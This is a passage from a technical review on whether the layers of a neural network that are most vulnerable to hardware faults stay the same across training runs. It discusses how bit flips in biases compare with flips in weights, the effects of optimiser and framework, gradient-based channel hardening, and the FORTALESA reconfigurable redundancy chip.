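### What the training runs still share

Even a perfect correlation across seeds would not prove that the architecture alone determines the profile. All the runs share a dataset, a training recipe and a number format, and any of these could make the same layers critical in every run.

The number format is a clear example. Many 8-bit networks store their biases as 32-bit integers. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) flipped single random bits in such networks in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*. In ResNet-18, a flip in the high-precision values lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while a flip in the 8-bit values had a median loss of zero. Across six convolutional networks, the average squared change in the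 output scores was 65 to 12,000 times as large for a flip in a typical set of biases as for one in a typical set of weights.

This could make the first layer look critical after every retraining. With three input channels, 64 filters of size 3 × 3 and 64 biases, the first layer has 13,824 weight bits and 2,048 bias bits, so 12.9 per cent of random flips hit a bias. A later layer with 64 input channels has the same number of bias bits but 294,912 weight bits, so the share is only 0.7 per cent. The difference would appear with every seed, but it could largely disappear if the chip stored or protected its biases differently. A campaign that injects faults only into weights would not detect it.

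The optimiser and the software can also matter. Bolchini, Bosio and colleagues report in *A Benchmark Suite to Evaluate DNN’s Resilience*, a short paper on the same collection of networks, that networks trained with the Adam optimiser generally masked over 12 per cent more faults than those trained with stochastic gradient descent. They also converted trained networks from the PyTorch framework to TensorFlow and injected the same faults into both versions. In ResNet-20, 41.65 per cent of faults left the output scores completely unchanged in PyTorch, compared with 46.65 per cent in TensorFlow, although the network had not been retrained. The share of wrong predictions differed by only about 0.01 points. Changed predictions are therefore a safer measure here than any change in the scores, and all the campaigns should run in one framework.

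To separate the effect of the architecture from those of the dataset, optimiser and number format, the experimenter needs to repeat the comparison, changing one of these three at a time and training several seeds for each change. Training with injected faults would be a demanding test, since Zahid and colleagues found that it greatly reduced the damage from the worst channel. If profiles agree as well across training recipes as across seeds, the architecture is the best explanation. If they agree across seeds but differ between recipes, the profile depends on both the architecture and the recipe. A company that always retrains with the same recipe could still use such a profile.

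Untrained networks provide another control. *Probing Layer-Wise Robustness and Sensitivity of Speech Enhancement Models* (2025) measured how strongly background noise in a recording changed the activations in each layer of a network that cleans up speech. The trained network's most sensitive layer scored 0.0226, while no layer in any of three untrained copies scored above 0.0011, so training had created the profile. Its basic shape was there after one epoch, when its correlation with the final profile was 0.76. By epoch 36 the correlation had reached 0.99.

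An untrained classifier only guesses, so a hardware fault can hardly lower its accuracy, but an experimenter could still measure how far the fault changes its output scores. A profile that appears without training must come from the architecture or the method of setting the starting weights. A profile that appears only after training may still be the same after every training run, so its absence from an untrained network does not show that it varies between runs.

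### Protection in silicon and in software

Some chips have a separate circuit for each layer, and a designer can build extra copies of the most critical circuits. Because these copies are fixed, they are worth building only if later training runs have the same critical layers.

Software protection can change with the network. Ahmadilivani, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Fault Tolerance for CNNs Using Parameter Vulnerability Based Hardening and Pruning*, add it to a trained network without altering the chip. They estimate each channel's vulnerability from gradients:

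$$V = \sum_{i \neq t} \frac{\sum_{w}\left|\dfrac{\partial (Z_i - Z_t)}{\partial w}\right|^2}{\left|Z_i - Z_t\right|^2}$$

where *Z*ₜ is the score of the predicted class, *Z*ᵢ is the score of another class and the inner sum covers the channel's weights. A channel ranks high if small changes in its weights could quickly close the gap between the predicted class and a rival.

The program then duplicates the most vulnerable channels and adds a correction step after each layer. If one copy of a value falls outside the range that its channel produced on the training images, the program uses the other. If both copies are within the range but differ, it uses the smaller, since large errors do more harm. If both are outside the range, it substitutes zero. It also replaces out-of-range values with zero in channels that have no duplicate.

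Duplicating every channel doubles the memory and arithmetic and makes the network take up to 1.83 times as long to run. Triplicating them adds twice as much memory as duplicating them. The range checks alone held the average accuracy drop below 4 per cent at high bit error rates and added up to 11.4 per cent to the running time. Duplicating 15 per cent of the channels reduced the remaining drop by 17 per cent in AlexNet, 38 per cent in VGG-11 and 24 per cent in VGG-16, and added a further 6.7 to 12 per cent to the running time.

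Most of the benefit therefore came from the range checks, which do not depend on a channel ranking. Ahmadilivani and colleagues do not report results for duplicating a random 15 per cent of channels, so the value of the ranking is uncertain. A retraining experiment could measure it by protecting a new network three times, once with its own list of critical channels, once with the list from the previous training run and once with a random list. If the previous list works no better than the random one, an engineer should recompute the list after every retraining. The ranges need recomputing too, since they come from the trained network's activations.

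*FORTALESA* (Cherezova, Jutman and Jenihhin, 2025) presents a reconfigurable chip design with a 48 × 48 grid of MAC units that can switch between three modes while a network is running. Without redundancy, every unit computes a different output. In dual mode, two neighbouring units compute the same sum, and the chip either averages their results or sets the bits that disagree to zero. In triple mode, three units compute the same sum and vote on the result. A control signal selects the mode, so the controlling processor can run fragile layers in triple mode and robust ones without redundancy.

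Depending on the version, the reconfigurable grid takes up 12 to 23 per cent more chip area than an ordinary grid, uses 11 to 22 per cent more power, and has a maximum clock speed 7 to 25 per cent lower. Triple mode cuts the number of outputs the grid computes at once to a third, or to a quarter in the versions that use groups of four units. Cherezova and colleagues calculate that their design needs on average a sixth of the resources of permanent triplication, measured by area multiplied by power. A smaller grid of 24 × 32 units with permanent triplication scores better on this measure, but it is always slow. The reconfigurable grid is therefore worth using only if many layers can safely run without full protection.

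If layer profiles survive retraining, an engineer can choose the modes once for each architecture. Otherwise, the same chip still works, but the engineer must run a fault-injection campaign on each new network before choosing its modes. Where repeated campaigns are impractical, Pyne and colleagues suggest storing the weights in sign-magnitude form to reduce the variation between training runs, but the engineer would still not know which layers to protect.
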